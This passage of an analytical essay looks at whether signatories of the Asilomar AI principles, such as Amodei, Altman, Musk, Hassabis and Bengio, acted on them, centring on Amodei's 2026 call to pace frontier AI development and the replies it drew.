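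These pauses are evidence of how companies behave, but only indirect evidence of what signatories have done. Altman leads OpenAI and Amodei leads Anthropic, and neither is a confirmed signatory.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei has warned about powerful AI for years while building it. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In June, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

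On 12 September he went further. "We Must Pace the Frontier" called on the industry to slow down the rate at which it improves AI capabilities. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was already "starting to happen", though not yet without human involvement, and that safety work was falling behind. He did not ask for a moratorium. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would get the same kind of access to AI companies as employees have.
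- Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Governments would extend that coordination to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He argued that by 2026 researchers had much more evidence about how advanced systems fail, so extra time would be more useful. He thought one or two more years before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk.

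He also warned that without enough safeguards, AI could within six to 12 months be able to direct swarms of agents that could take over large parts of the internet. If he meant the same milestone in both cases, the industry would have to slow its progress to between a half and a fifth of the current rate. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted less than a month in total.

The replies came quickly. Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", although the details still needed work, and connected it with his own standards body (Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*). Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The next day he parted company with Amodei on one point. Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that companies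 could coordinate, whereas Altman thought they need not wait for an exemption or for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, fairly treated the replies as support for a slowdown, but they fell far short of accepting the plan. Altman committed OpenAI to one of its three steps. Musk expressed agreement, which requires about as little as signing a petition, and committed xAI to nothing. Hassabis pointed to a body that did not yet exist.

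### Joining the race, or trying to steer it

On an unfriendly reading, people who endorsed a warning about superintelligence then competed to build it. OpenAI's founders wanted to overtake Google, according to evidence at the trial. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Musk started xAI after leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever left to start Safe Superintelligence. Each founder could claim to be more careful than the developers they distrusted, but each new company added a competitor. Employees of these companies admitted in "Pacing the Frontier" that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

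In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies this reading to Amodei. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and sees a potential market of $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, so the leader has less to lose from one than a company trying to catch up. This is a reason to want somebody else to set the pace, but it does not make the warning false.

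The sympathetic reading is that someone will build advanced AI anyway, and that careful people can do more from inside the companies building it. Safety researchers do need capable models to study. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well as several long-term safety teams (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*). He later told the Senate that Anthropic "aims to lead by example" in making AI safer and more controllable (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The strategy had at least one visible success in September 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on independent evaluators within a day.

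But rivals copy speed as readily as caution, and nobody can observe what would have happened if these people had stayed out. The most useful evidence would be a company making a sacrifice to keep a safety commitment, such as giving up its lead. The short pauses of 2026 involved some sacrifices, especially the shelved release, but OpenAI resumed training within weeks. Both readings may also be true of the same person, since a founder can sincerely want a safer race and still speed it up.

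### Why a match with a principle does not show its effect

Several of these people held their views before they signed. Musk funded safety research in 2015, and Russell helped organise the Puerto Rico conference that January. Their beliefs probably led them to sign, and can also explain what they did afterwards.

Advances in AI, rather than signing the Asilomar principles, seem to have made Bengio a campaigner. He became one in 2023, six years after signing, after language models had improved faster than he expected. The same advances can explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who is also a pioneer of deep learning but not a known signatory, left Google that spring to give similar warnings.

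Known signatories also behaved much like other people in the same jobs. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, who each headed a leading AI company, made the same choices about the two 2023 letters, and all three backed pacing in 2026. LeCun remained as sceptical after signing the principles as he had been before.

Conduct that breaks a principle is equally hard to interpret. Musk might have been even less cautious at xAI if he had never signed, and comparing so few people can't rule that out.

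Better evidence would be a record from the time of a decision, such as an email in which a signatory cited Principle 22 before approving a training run, or board minutes quoting Principle 23. Some internal records are already public. Lawyers in Musk's case submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes from OpenAI's early years, including Brockman's diaries. A historian could search them for any mention of Asilomar.
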